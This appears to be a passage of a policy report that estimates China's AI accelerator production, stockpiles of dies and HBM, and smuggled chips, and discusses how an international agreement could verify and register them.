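| SemiAnalysis | 2025 | Nearly 1.5 million | Chips' worth of SMIC logic |
| Huawei's reported target | 2026 | 1.6 million | Dies |
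| Institute for Progress | 2026 | 62,000–160,000 | Equivalents of Nvidia's B300 |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | 1.5 million | Finished chips |

Huawei's current accelerators have two logic dies each, so the reported 2026 target of 1.6 million dies would make at most 800,000 chips. Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 million chips for 2026 includes about 430,000 of the older 910C, which depend on stockpiled and smuggled memory. The other 1.07 million are the new Ascend 950 and need about 2.1 million dies, only a third more than the target.

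In June testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, Feith (2026) quoted the estimate from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. By 4-bit arithmetic, one B300 equals 6.75 Ascend 950s, so the institute's range works out to 420,000 to 1.08 million Ascend 950s, or roughly 210,000 to 550,000 H100e. Epoch AI's estimate for Ascend 950s alone is about 540,000 H100e, near the top of that range.

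AEI's figure is much higher because it is an upper limit. Fedasiuk and Torres start with the 129 immersion DUV machines that ASML shipped in 2024 and assign about 90 of them to Chinese buyers. Each machine can process at least 275 wafers an hour, or 2.4 million passes a year if it runs continuously, so 90 machines could make 216 million passes. At 80 passes per wafer, that is 2.7 million wafers a year, or 225,000 a month. SemiAnalysis put SMIC's entire advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025.

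No fab could reach the ceiling. Machines stop for maintenance, and Chinese companies bought many of the DUV machines to make memory and mature-node chips. A production line also needs much more equipment than lithography machines. Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years* reports that SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, told investors that some equipment the company had bought early might not go into use in 2026 because the machines that go with it had not arrived. Still, the ceiling makes it unlikely that a shortage of DUV machines is limiting Huawei.

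Most of these figures also come from the debate over export controls. Kessler was speaking for the department that runs the controls, while SemiAnalysis and AEI were both calling for tighter ones, so the figures are probably somewhat slanted in both directions.

### Capacity in 2026

Estimates of wafer output vary as widely as estimates of chip output. According to Tom's Hardware, Nikkei reported that China made fewer than 20,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and 5 nm and planned to reach 100,000 within one to two years. SemiAnalysis estimated about 50,000 for SMIC alone. The bank UBS estimated 30,000 to 50,000 a month in 2025 for all nodes at 28 nm and below, which would leave much less for 7 nm. Patel and colleagues forecast 60,000 a month for SMIC's advanced nodes in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. TrendForce, citing the Financial Times, reported in August 2025 that SMIC planned to double its 7 nm capacity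 in 2026.

SMIC's accounts are of little help in estimating its leading-edge output because, unlike TSMC, it does not publish revenue by node. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reports that SMIC used 93.7 percent of its capacity in the second quarter. *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles* (Ma, 2026) reports that revenue rose again in the third quarter, to a record $3.19 billion. SMIC credited demand for AI-related chips, but its examples were specialty memory, controllers and BCD chips (used to manage power), so outsiders cannot infer accelerator output from the growth.

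Demand for Chinese AI chips exceeds supply. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, describe SMIC's 7nm capacity as a more immediate constraint on these chips than design skill. Huawei brought forward its Ascend schedule in September and admitted that supply could not keep up, according to Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*. SETN's *中國輝達？* (2026) reports that Huawei's rotating chairman said the company could not satisfy even Chinese demand. Huawei's next big cluster will connect 4,096 chips instead of the planned 15,488.

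A second Chinese company is joining SMIC at 7 nm. In March 2026 Reuters reported that Huali, the contract chipmaking business of Hua Hong Group, was preparing a 7 nm process at Fab 6 in Shanghai. *China chipmaker readies 7 nm production as Beijing ramps up self-sufficiency drive* (2026), Dawn's version of the report, gives the planned capacity as a few thousand wafers a month by the end of the year. Huali's sister company had completed its purchase of 97.5 percent of Huali by September, according to Chen's *Hua Hong Grace completes Huali Micoelectronics acquisition, state parent raises stake* (2026).

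Huawei's own role in chipmaking is the least clear part of the estimate. TrendForce's *China Reportedly to Triple AI Chip Output Next Year* (2025) cites a Financial Times report that one fab dedicated to Huawei's AI chips would open by the end of 2025 and two more in 2026. Together they could exceed SMIC's output on comparable lines. The owners of the three fabs were unclear, and Huawei denied planning a fab of its own. Patel and colleagues believe Huawei owns and runs them, and point to the $7.3 billion it spent on chipmaking equipment in 2024, which made it the world's fourth-largest buyer. The planned capacity seems plausible to me, but the actual output is unknown because nobody has published wafer figures for these fabs.

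### One year of Ascend 950 output

The Ascend 950, Huawei's main accelerator for 2026, makes a good test case because Huawei seems to have designed it around SMIC's yields. The 910C used two logic dies of about 665 square millimeters, and the 950 uses two of about 400. If defects fall evenly across a wafer, the share of dies that escape them is

yield = e^(−defects per cm² × die area in cm²)

As an illustration, Epoch AI uses a 70 percent yield on a 137-square-millimeter Kirin phone chip. That implies 0.26 defects per square centimeter, which gives a yield of 35 percent for the 950's 400-square-millimeter die and 18 percent for the 910C's 665-square-millimeter die. A wafer has room for about 143 of the smaller dies or 80 of the larger, so it produces roughly 50 good dies for the 950 or 14 for the 910C. The 950 is slower, at about 0.5 H100e against 0.8, but a wafer of 950s provides more than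 twice as much compute. McGuire reads the weaker chip as a possible sign that SMIC is struggling. That is consistent with these yields, but the smaller die also raises the amount of compute SMIC can make.

Phone chips use wafers that could otherwise go to AI chips. If Huawei shipped 100 million Kirin phones and tablets over about 37 months, each with a 137-square-millimeter die made at a 70 percent yield, they used around 8,400 wafers a month. That would be more than 40 percent of Nikkei's 20,000 but less than a fifth of SemiAnalysis's 45,000.

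The table combines low, middle and high assumptions for all three unknowns. Every case assumes two dies per chip and an 80 percent packaging yield, the figure Epoch AI uses for the 910C.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced wafers a month | 20,000 | 45,000 | 60,000 |
| Share left after phones and other chips | 40% | 50% | 70% |
| Die yield | 20% | 35% | 50% |
| Good dies per wafer | 29 | 50 | 72 |
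| Ascend 950s a year | 1.1 million | 5.4 million | 14.4 million |
| H100e a year | 0.55 million | 2.7 million | 7.3 million |

The high case is 13 times the low one. Wafers account for a factor of 3, yield for 2.5 and the share for phones for 1.75, so knowing any one of them exactly would still leave a wide range.

Epoch AI's estimate of 1.07 million Ascend 950s almost exactly matches the low case. Either SMIC's output really is that low, or SMIC can make many more logic chips than Huawei can pair with memory. Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis both favor the second explanation, so a verifier who knew China's HBM supply could set a tighter limit on chip output than the wafer count allows. That limit is already loosening, because half of the chips in Epoch AI's 2026 estimate are a version of the 950 that probably uses memory closer to the kind in phones, which China makes in large quantities. This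 version has less than half the memory bandwidth of the HBM version, so it suits only part of the work of running a model.

### Known fabs, mislabeled lines and secret fabs

At a known fab such as SMIC's, outside estimates of output are too imprecise to detect a small diversion. Making 5,000 H100e of Ascend 950s takes about 500 wafers at the middle yield and about 870 at the low yield. SMIC would start 500 wafers in eight hours at SemiAnalysis's capacity figure and in 18 hours at Nikkei's. Estimates from revenue, satellite images or machine imports will never be accurate to within a day's production, so outside monitoring can show whether China is making hundreds of thousands of accelerators but cannot rule out a diversion of 10,000.

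A known fab can also be making something other than what outsiders think. Hua Hong's website listed Fab 6 as a 22 and 28 nm plant while Huali was developing its 7 nm process there. The listing may well have been accurate for the chips the fab was selling, but anyone who sorted Chinese fabs by advertised node would have missed the 7 nm work. Reuters learned of it from four unnamed people about a year after development began. With enough memory, Fab 6 could supply about 360,000 H100e a year if it reached 3,000 wafers a month and made dies like the 950's at the middle yield.

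Equipment lists might not have exposed Fab 6, since the same immersion DUV machines can be used to make both 28 nm and 7 nm chips. Fedasiuk and Torres describe SMIC testing a machine designed for 28 nm on 7 nm chips. This overlap is a practical reason for the 28 nm threshold in the treaty draft by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, which would subject a plant like Fab 6 to monitoring whichever node it claimed.

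Secret fabs are harder to assess because the public evidence is weak. ChinaTechNews.com's *Leaving Apple, Intel, and Nvidia in the dust?* (2026) repeats a claim, based on media reports and analysts' posts, that Huawei controls at least 11 fabs through state-owned fronts. Huawei denies it. Even if the claim is true, most of these plants have been noticed, though their owners and products are obscure. A full-size fab is hard to conceal because it needs large clean rooms, hundreds of specialized machines, and a lot of power and water.

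But a violator doesn't need a full-size fab. Even at a 5 percent yield, the dies for 5,000 H100e would take about 3,500 wafers, or under 300 a month for a year, which is the scale of a pilot line. According to Tom's Hardware, two Huawei-linked companies, PengXinWei and Dongguan Guangmao, are building pilot lines and development capacity, with some of the work aimed at nodes beyond 10 nm.

### Whether a secret fab could make frontier chips

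Koopmanschap and Barten argued in July 2026 that covert fabs cannot yet make frontier chips. The best evidence against this claim is a December 2025 Reuters report that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had built a prototype EUV machine. The team finished the machine in early 2025, most of a year before the public learned of it. It filled almost a whole factory floor and produced EUV light, but it had not made a working chip. The government was aiming for working chips by 2028, and people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

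The report of China's EUV prototype does not refute the claim, because making EUV light is far from printing billions of transistors at a usable yield. Epoch AI also expects SMIC to stay at 5 nm-class density or worse until at least the end of the decade. But the prototype undermines confidence that outsiders would notice promptly when the claim stops being true. China kept a machine that large out of public view for months, and it would have strong reason to hide the first fab that uses one.

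The claim also covers only frontier chips. SMIC's 7 nm chips can already provide thousands of H100e, and Scher and Thiergart's proposal to track EUV machines would not detect a secret DUV line making such chips. Import records for DUV machines would help for now, since ASML makes 90 percent of the immersion type. But DIGITIMES's *Shanghai rises as China's lithography hub* (2026) mentions reports that a Chinese-made immersion machine has entered mass production, and import records would not include those machines.

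### What access would settle

SMIC's production records, from wafer starts to test results, would let inspectors replace all three guesses in the table with measurements. SMIC could falsify the records, but they would have to match the exposure counts on its lithography machines, its purchases of blank wafers and its stock of masks.

Exit monitoring would catch batches that the records omit. Inspectors would count the wafers leaving for packaging and examine a few dies. They could easily tell a 400-square-millimeter accelerator die from a phone chip a third of its size, and could use an electron microscope to identify the process that made it. TechInsights did this with the Mate 60 Pro's chip, but its sample came from a shop months after the chip left the fab. Exit monitoring would have exposed a 7 nm line at Fab 6 when the first wafers left.

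To find undeclared fabs, an agreement would also need a right to inspect suspect sites on short notice and a way to decide which sites are suspect. Equipment servicing is a promising way to identify them. Fedasiuk and Torres say that the DUV machines in China need specialized maintenance about every six months, and that ASML often does the work on site. ASML's service records could therefore show where many of the machines are, and inspectors could ask about any machine that stopped receiving service. For Chinese-made machines, inspectors would need the same records from the Chinese manufacturer.

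## Counting dies, memory and chips stockpiled before a cut-off

Monitors who gained full access to every fab today would still miss parts made earlier. For example, the 430,000 Ascend 910Cs that Epoch AI forecasts for Huawei in 2026 depend on memory that Huawei stockpiled in late 2024 or obtained through smugglers in 2025. At about 0.8 H100e each, these chips would provide nearly two-fifths of Huawei's compute for the year. Monitors would find almost none of this memory in Samsung's 2026 sales records, because Samsung sold most of it two years earlier.

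### Why parts pile up before a control

Once a fab has tested a wafer, its owner can keep the dies in dry storage for years before packaging them. The industry calls a store of finished dies a die bank. HBM stacks can be stored for just as long.

A die bank takes up little space. The dies for 5,000 H100e of Ascend 910Cs would come from 300 to 400 wafers, which fit in fewer than 20 standard carriers. Bare dies are also hard to recognize. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to identify today's AI chips by their large HBM capacity and specialized matrix-multiply circuits, but a bare die has no HBM attached, so an inspector would have to examine the circuits.

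Buyers stockpile when they expect a ban. According to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, the US plan to cut off China's supply of advanced HBM leaked to Bloomberg in August 2024. The government announced the control on December 2 and required full compliance by December 31. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung shipped 7 million HBM stacks to China between those two dates.

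The US left much less time in November 2026, when it published new chip rules on the 16th and put them into force on the 19th. States negotiating a treaty could not give so little notice. They would probably spend months or years bargaining in public, and each would know roughly when it had to declare its chips, so the worst hoarding would probably happen just before the initial declaration.

### How Huawei got dies from TSMC

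US rules cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020. Huawei got around them by having other companies place its orders. Epoch AI identifies Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, as one of these companies and estimates that Huawei bought about $500 million of 7 nm wafers through it in 2024. Sophgo has denied doing business with Huawei.

The scheme came to light in October 2024, when TechInsights took apart an Ascend 910B and found a logic die made by TSMC. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* reports that TSMC stopped shipping to Huawei's intermediaries and opened an internal investigation. But the dies already delivered were in China, and an unnamed Taiwanese official later told the New York Times that Huawei had obtained them.

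TechInsights (2025) reported in August that its first analyses of the newer 910C also found TSMC dies, along with HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix. According to Notebookcheck, TSMC replied that this was the same die TechInsights had analyzed in October 2024, and that it had stopped making and selling the die since then. If so, Huawei was still building its best accelerator in 2025 with dies TSMC had delivered by late 2024.

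Government officials told CSIS that TSMC made more than 2 million dies and that Huawei had all of them, while Patel and colleagues put the total at more than 2.9 million.

The value of the order offers a rough check. At CSET's price of $9,346 for a 7 nm wafer, $500 million buys about 53,500 wafers. Each wafer has room for about 80 of Huawei's 665-square-millimeter dies, which makes about 4.3 million dies in all. TSMC would have needed a yield of 47 percent to get 2 million good dies and 68 percent to get 2.9 million.

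CSIS reports that 41.5 percent of Nvidia's GPU dies were free of defects when Nvidia moved to TSMC's 7 nm process in 2020. At the same defect density, about 49 percent of Huawei's smaller dies would be free of defects, which fits the lower estimate better. But TSMC had four more years to improve the process, and Huawei could have accepted dies with small defects, so the higher estimate is also possible.

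### From dies to H100e

Each Ascend 910C needs two of these dies, so 2.9 million dies could make at most 1.45 million chips before packaging losses. Industry sources told CSIS that about 75 percent of 910Cs survived packaging.

| | CSIS's estimate | Patel and colleagues' estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Dies from TSMC | 2 million | 2.9 million |
| Ascend 910Cs, at two dies each | 1 million | 1.45 million |
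| After 75% packaging yield | 750,000 | 1.09 million |
| H100e, at 0.8 each | 600,000 | 870,000 |

The higher total is about as much compute as Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in all of 2026. Even the lower total is 120 times the 5,000 H100e that might be enough for a violation.

These totals are maximums for two reasons. First, Huawei put many of the dies into the older 910B, which uses one die and delivers about 0.32 H100e, a fifth less per die than the 910C. Second, the 0.8 ratio compares the peak speeds of the 910C and the H100. CSIS reports that the 910C delivered about 60 percent of an H100's inference performance when the Chinese AI company DeepSeek evaluated it. At that ratio, the totals would fall to 450,000 and 650,000.

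### How memory limits the store

A 910C also needs eight 16-gigabyte HBM stacks, so whichever part runs out first sets the number of chips:

chips from the store = packaging yield × the smaller of (dies ÷ 2) and (HBM stacks ÷ 8)

Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung sold China 11.4 million memory stacks directly, and that other suppliers and routes brought the total to 13 million. That is enough for 1.6 million 910Cs before packaging losses. CSIS gives no total, but its industry sources said Huawei had bought enough for at least a year of planned production, mostly from Samsung and possibly through shell companies.

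Epoch AI starts with the same 13 million stacks and subtracts what Huawei has used, assuming 20 percent of the memory is lost in packaging.

| | HBM stacks |
|---|---|
| Bought by Chinese companies before the control | 13 million |
| Huawei's share, assumed to be 80% | 10.4 million |
| Used for 300,000 Ascend 910Bs, at four each | 1.5 million |
| Used for 610,000 Ascend 910Cs, at eight each | 6.1 million |
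| Left at the start of 2026 | 2.8 million |

The remaining 2.8 million stacks would make 280,000 more 910Cs, or about 220,000 H100e. The calculation depends heavily on the assumed 80 percent share. If Huawei had received 90 percent, it would have had 4.1 million stacks left.

Huawei's 10.4 million memory stacks would have been enough for about a million 910Cs, and so would its TSMC dies. Each 910C needs both, so adding the two stockpiles together would count the same chips twice. Huawei's SMIC dies need memory too, so they raise the total only if there are stacks left over.

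Some HBM kept reaching China after the ban. Patel and colleagues say two Samsung distributors, CoAsia Electronics and Faraday, supplied China with non-functional chips that had HBM attached, and buyers could presumably remove and reuse the memory. They believe this trade has stopped. Epoch AI estimates its size by assuming the distributors' unusually high revenue came from smuggling and dividing it by $15 per gigabyte. This gives enough memory for about 150,000 Ascend 910Cs in 2025, but Epoch AI calls the method highly speculative.

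China's own HBM production is still small. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT, the country's largest memory maker, to produce about 2 million stacks in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that CXMT and a smaller company, XMC, will supply enough HBM for about 240,000 of Huawei's newer Ascend 950s this year. But CXMT is expanding quickly. Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis's projection that CXMT will start 100,000 HBM wafers a month by the end of 2028, up from 5,000 at the end of 2025.

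That expansion could also bring into use any logic dies Huawei has stockpiled. Patel and colleagues calculated that Huawei could have made 1.175 million Ascends in 2025 with enough HBM, instead of 805,000. SMIC could have made logic dies for many of the other 370,000 anyway, and Huawei could keep those dies until it has memory to pair with them. The Ascend 950 suits this well because its HBM and slower-memory versions use the same compute die.

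The 950 with HBM has four sites that each need a 24-gigabyte stack, so it cannot use the old 16-gigabyte Samsung stacks. Epoch AI therefore assumes that all the remaining Samsung memory goes into 910Cs. An inspector who found a store of parts would have to check that they fit together before converting the count to H100e.

### How much of the store is left

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected the TSMC dies to run out by about June 2026. Their shipment figures allow a rough check of that forecast. In 2024, Huawei shipped about 450,000 910Bs and 50,000 910Cs, which contained 550,000 dies. SMIC was still struggling to start production, so TSMC probably made nearly all of them. With a 75 percent packaging yield, Huawei would have used about 730,000 dies.

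Huawei shipped 653,000 910Cs in 2025. If TSMC made all their dies, as Notebookcheck assumes, Huawei used another 1.74 million TSMC dies that year. That would leave about 430,000 of the 2.9 million at the start of 2026, enough for three months of production at the 2025 rate. The June forecast looks reasonable, since a memory shortage would have slowed production.

If CSIS's lower figure is right, Huawei had only about 1.27 million TSMC dies left after 2024, enough for 475,000 910Cs. Those dies would have run out before the end of 2025, and SMIC would have made the dies for the year's remaining 178,000 910Cs.

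So if SMIC made the dies for all 152,000 910Bs, TSMC dies went into between 59 and 81 percent of the 805,000 Ascends that Huawei shipped in 2025. The US Commerce Department's figure of 200,000 Ascends would also fit this range if, as Epoch AI suggests, it covered only chips made entirely in China. The other 605,000 would be 75 percent of the total, though some of those could have SMIC dies and Samsung memory.

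Huawei's stockpile has probably run out or nearly run out. Epoch AI assumes in its model that Huawei will use the last of it in 2026. Liang (2026), in *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China*, reported in August that customers had bought every available 910C, so Huawei had little commercial reason to hold back usable parts. But nobody outside China has inspected the warehouses, and a sellout would look the same if the government had kept 20,000 dies.

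### Finished chips bought before a ban

Chinese companies also stockpiled complete accelerators. High-Flyer, the hedge fund that owns DeepSeek, had more than 10,000 Nvidia A100s by mid-2022, before the first US limits on AI chips. Only four other companies in China had as many.

The October 2022 limits applied to chips that exceeded thresholds for both processing power and the speed of links between chips. Nvidia responded by slowing the links. It altered finished A100s by blowing electrical fuses on them and sold them in China as A800s, then made a similar version of the H100, the H800. Former officials told CSIS that the government understood the problem by December 2022. It did not ban the two chips until October 2023, so Chinese customers had about a year to buy them legally.

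*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) cites reports that Chinese companies spent $5 billion on A800s and H800s in 2023, and estimates that this bought at least 200,000 chips, assuming an average price of $25,000. The number depends heavily on the mix, because at Epoch AI's prices $5 billion would buy 500,000 A800s at $10,000 each or 167,000 H800s at $30,000 each.

The mix of A800s and H800s matters much less when the chips are converted to H100e. An A800 has about 0.32 times the processing speed of an H100, and an H800 has the same speed as an H100, so the totals are 158,000 and 167,000 H100e. The total would be lower if the $5 billion included orders that the October ban stopped. Nvidia's revenue from China over the whole year the chips were on sale was a little over $9 billion, including chips for other uses. That would pay for about 300,000 H100e, which is an upper limit.

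Nvidia's next chip for China was the H20, on sale from February 2024 until the US banned it in April 2025. Nvidia reportedly shipped about 1 million in 2024, and Epoch AI estimates another $4.6 billion in sales in spring 2025, or about 400,000 chips at $11,400 each. Together these chips total around 210,000 H100e, close to ChinaTalk's estimate of 224,000.

H20 sales in spring 2025, the last quarter of sales, were 40 percent higher than the 2024 average of about $3.3 billion a quarter. Some buyers probably expected a ban, but DeepSeek's success in January had also raised demand for AI chips.

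These purchases add up to about 370,000 H100e, compared with 600,000 to 870,000 for the TSMC dies, and are much easier to count. The chips are already packaged with memory, so an analyst can convert them to H100e at full value. Nvidia has records of its first buyers, and TSMC's production records already include the dies. The remaining uncertainty is where the chips are now.

### Reconstructing a stockpile

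To estimate a die bank at the start of an agreement, a verifier would subtract the dies already used from those the fabs delivered:

dies in store = good dies delivered − (finished chips × dies per chip ÷ packaging yield)

The number of dies delivered can be estimated from past wafer orders. A cooperating fab can provide records of the wafers shipped for each design and test results showing how many dies worked. Inspectors should ask for these records for every large logic die, whoever ordered it, because the orders they most need to find will probably be under another company's name. The records don't cover fabs that refuse access, and they may omit partly defective dies if the fab counts them as rejects. CSIS says that an unknown share of SMIC's Ascend dies work at reduced performance and that customers have little interest in them, but a government short of compute might want them.

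The verifier then has to work out who really owned each order. TSMC's records would have shown Sophgo as an ordinary customer. The US rules that took effect in November 2026 close part of this gap with restrictions based on where a company is headquartered. The *Economic Observer*, a Chinese business newspaper, reports that fabs and packaging companies can no longer approve advanced chips themselves based on transistor count if the designer or its ultimate parent is based in mainland China, Macau, or one of five other countries, including Singapore and Malaysia. A Chinese company ordering under its own name would now need a license or an official ruling that its chip is not controlled.

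An intermediary based elsewhere with a hidden owner could still pass identity checks. Patel and colleagues believe that Huawei was still using shell companies in 2025 to get networking chips from TSMC, and that it had obtained a data center processor made on TSMC's 5 nm process. If they are right, identity checks were still failing after the Sophgo case. The chip's design may be better evidence of who the customer is. Huawei had planned to have TSMC make a 7 nm accelerator in 2020, so TSMC may already have had an older Huawei design to compare with Sophgo's.

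Packaging records show how many dies have become chips, but a state could hide dies by overstating its packaging losses. At the volume of Huawei's 2024 and 2025 shipments, reporting a 70 percent yield when the true yield is 75 percent would hide about 177,000 good dies, enough for 66,000 more 910Cs (53,000 H100e). To rule this out, inspectors would need to see the failed packages and match them to the reported losses. Losses from before the agreement would be much harder to check because the packaging company may have thrown the failed packages away.

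Memory sales also limit how many chips can be built, and Samsung's records would cover most of the HBM that reached China in 2024. But by Patel and colleagues' figures, 1.6 million stacks came from other suppliers or by other routes, enough to build 910Cs totaling about 120,000 H100e after packaging losses. Samsung's records also leave out HBM made in China and accelerators built without HBM.

Teardowns can show that a die bank exists and is still in use. A package usually carries a code for its assembly date, so a TSMC die inside a chip assembled long after TSMC stopped deliveries must have come from storage. The 910C that TechInsights analyzed provided this kind of evidence. But as with the Mate 60 Pro, a teardown cannot show quantities. Nor would a new 910C with SMIC dies prove that the TSMC dies are gone, because Huawei could be using both.

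The biggest problem is that the estimated stockpile is a small difference between two large numbers. With 2.9 million dies delivered and a packaging yield of 75 percent, Huawei would have had about 430,000 left at the start of 2026. With Epoch AI's yield of 80 percent, it would have had about 580,000. The extra 150,000 dies are roughly 50,000 H100e, ten times the amount that might be enough for a violation.

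## Tracing finished chips whose location is unknown

Finished accelerators are easier to count than stored parts, but verifiers also have to find them.

Verifiers won't count or look for an Ascend 950 from an undeclared production line, because nobody outside the program knows it exists. If a smuggler takes an Nvidia B200 into China, there are still records of it. TSMC has a record of its dies, Nvidia has a record of the finished chip, and a server maker has an invoice naming the first buyer.

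Verifiers can count missing chips like the B200 by subtracting the number inspectors find from the number in the makers' sales records. If the records show 2 million accelerators sold and inspectors find 1.9 million, then 100,000 are missing, and inspectors can ask about them by serial number. They have no such records for the Ascends.

### Chips with an owner but no address

The best public figures on who owns the world's accelerators come from Epoch AI, which tries to match the chips to companies. Koopmanschap and Barten use its data to break down a world total of 20.2 million accelerators.

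| | Millions |
|---|---|
| Traced to a named company | 15.7 |
| Attributed to China as a whole | 1.12 |
| Other owners, some known but small, some unknown | 3.36 |
| Total | 20.2 |

Koopmanschap and Barten call these units chips, but they are probably H100e. Epoch AI's study of chip smuggling, *Diversion and resale* (2026), puts 660,000 H100e at about 3 percent of the world's stock at the end of 2025, which implies a total near 22 million. If the proportions hold and Nvidia adds the expected 23 million H100e in 2026, close to 10 million H100e will have no named owner by the end of that year.

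Far fewer chips have a known location. Epoch AI has identified the data centers that house about 15 percent of the total, or 3 million. It looked only for facilities large enough to confirm from permits, company documents and satellite images, so inspectors with legal powers would find many more of the chips. Based on public evidence, at least 12.7 million have a known owner but no confirmed location.

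Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs since 2023, while Nvidia's inventory of Megaspeed's sites counted about 86,000. The other 50,000 or so, which Epoch AI converts to roughly 111,000 H100e, may be in China or somewhere legitimate. An analyst who assigns chips to owners from sales alone would credit all 136,000 to Megaspeed and miss the gap.

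Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the 4.5 million chips without a named company, "leaving on the order of a million chips unaccounted for". They show no calculation for the million, so it is a judgment about how much better a determined search would do. They use it as a rough limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

That limit makes sense for a private group, which would have to collect chips that nobody can trace. A government could also order companies under its control to hand over chips with good ownership records, and then declare fewer than it has. The United States is home to the biggest named owners, so the limit on what its government could hide would be many times higher than a million chips. For China, the limit would include the 1.12 million chips in the table and any smuggled chips.

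### Two ways to estimate smuggling

Most of the public evidence on missing chips concerns smuggling into China. Typically, a company outside China orders servers, supposedly for its own use, and passes them to brokers, who sell them to Chinese buyers. Prosecutors and reporters sometimes see the chips leave the legal supply chain and sometimes see them on sale in China. Epoch AI makes a separate estimate from each kind of evidence.

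Epoch AI lists the diversion cases from 2024 and 2025 that indictments and news reports describe. These total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two cases, Megaspeed and the indictment of several employees of the server maker Supermicro, account for nearly 90 percent of the compute. The US Department of Justice alleges that the Supermicro employees sent $2.5 billion of servers to a front company, but explicitly states only that $510 million worth reached China. Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion worth reached China. Its range for Megaspeed starts at zero.

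It then has to guess how much smuggling never came to light:

smuggled compute = alleged compute × share that reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected

If half of the 282,000 H100e reached China and investigators detect 25 percent of smuggling, the total smuggled is about 560,000 H100e. The total is 1.4 million if they detect 10 percent and 176,000 if they detect 80 percent. Epoch AI's simulation, which also varies the details of each case, gives almost the same result, with a median of 530,000 and a 90 percent interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

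Nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling. Epoch AI bases its median estimate of about 25 percent on the rates for tax evasion (25 percent) and corporate fraud (33 percent). It uses these comparisons because catching a repeat offender also exposes the earlier deals, which is less true of drug smuggling. Epoch AI gives the upper end of its range as 80 percent in the main text but 60 percent in a note.

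The resale estimate is based on sellers inside China, where selling these chips is legal and dealers advertise. In 2024, the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell them. Grunewald and Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, multiplied the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells. Epoch AI uses their ranges of 38 to 150 sellers in 2024 and 204 to 12,000 chips per seller per year. The midpoints of those ranges on a logarithmic scale are about 75 sellers and 1,600 chips each, which gives 120,000 chips. The CNAS estimate, published in June 2025, was 140,000 chips for 2024, with a 90 percent interval of 20,000 to 800,000.

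Epoch AI extends the method to 2025, allowing for some very large dealers during the months when the US banned the H20, and for buyers who arranged imports without a dealer. It estimates 700,000 H100e, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Averaging the two simulations, with more weight on the diversion simulation, gives the headline estimate of 660,000 H100e through 2025, with an interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

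The two methods share several cases and draw on the same newspaper investigations, so their agreement is less reassuring than it would be if they were independent. The resale market is still a useful check on the guess about detection, because a 10 percent detection rate would require a Chinese market far busier than the median one in the model.

### Why the smuggling estimates differ

ChinaTalk's method falls between the other two, as it projects CNAS's 2024 figure through 2025. The three estimates compare as follows, in H100e with 90 percent intervals.

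| | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | Uses CNAS | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025 | None | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) |
| Through 2025 | None | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The estimates differ more in chip type than in number. Through 2025, Epoch AI's count of smuggled chips is 23 percent higher than ChinaTalk's, but its estimate of their total compute is 47 percent higher. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes that 83 percent of the chips were H100s or H200s, while CNAS assumed 67 percent and a larger share of older A100s. For 2025, Epoch AI assumes that about half were Blackwells such as the B200, each equivalent to more than two H100s in compute. Epoch AI's mix is probably better, because reporters found Blackwells widely on sale in China that summer and the Supermicro indictment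 describes diversions of B200s from April.

Scher and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that between 100,000 and 1 million H100s had been smuggled. All of these ranges overlap, so the differences between their medians don't mean much. Even the low end of Epoch AI's interval is 58 times the 5,000 H100e that might be enough for a violation.

The 1.12 million chips that the ownership data attribute to China probably do not include smuggled ones. Epoch AI describes the alleged smuggling cases as a quarter of what China imported legally or made itself, which implies a legal and domestic total of about 1.13 million, close to the ownership figure. If so, the smuggled chips are listed under their first buyers or among the 3.36 million chips with unknown owners. The median estimate of 660,000 smuggled chips would be about a fifth of those with unknown owners.

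None of the three estimates covers rented compute or smuggling to countries other than China. Chinese companies can rent accelerators in data centers abroad, which US rules generally allowed when Epoch AI published its estimate in April 2026. Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*, describes the rule that changed this on November 19. A data center outside the US now needs a license to supply more than 12 million points of processing performance (about 760 H100s, at 15,824 points each) to companies headquartered in China. Data centers already over the limit have until February 17, 2027.

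These rented chips sit in a known building with a known owner, so a verifier would not count them as hidden. Inspectors would have to monitor their use to find out what the customer runs on them. An agreement that assigned each state only the chips on its territory would credit this compute to Malaysia or Singapore, even if a Chinese company used all of it.

### Building the first register

The register in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would list the location, type, quantity and serial numbers of the chips in every cluster above 16 H100e, and how the chips are connected. Each government first has to find the clusters within its borders, including those that owners do not report. The other parties then have to confirm that the government searched properly and is not hiding any.

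Owners would have to report their own clusters. Governments would check those reports against several years of sales records from chip designers, such as Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, and from server makers, such as Dell and Supermicro. Inspectors would visit suspicious sites, and investigators would interview the technicians who build and maintain data centers. Governments could also buy chips, or offer cheap electricity to owners who move theirs into a monitored facility. Governments would buy broken chips at a reduced price, so that nobody repairs them and runs them secretly.

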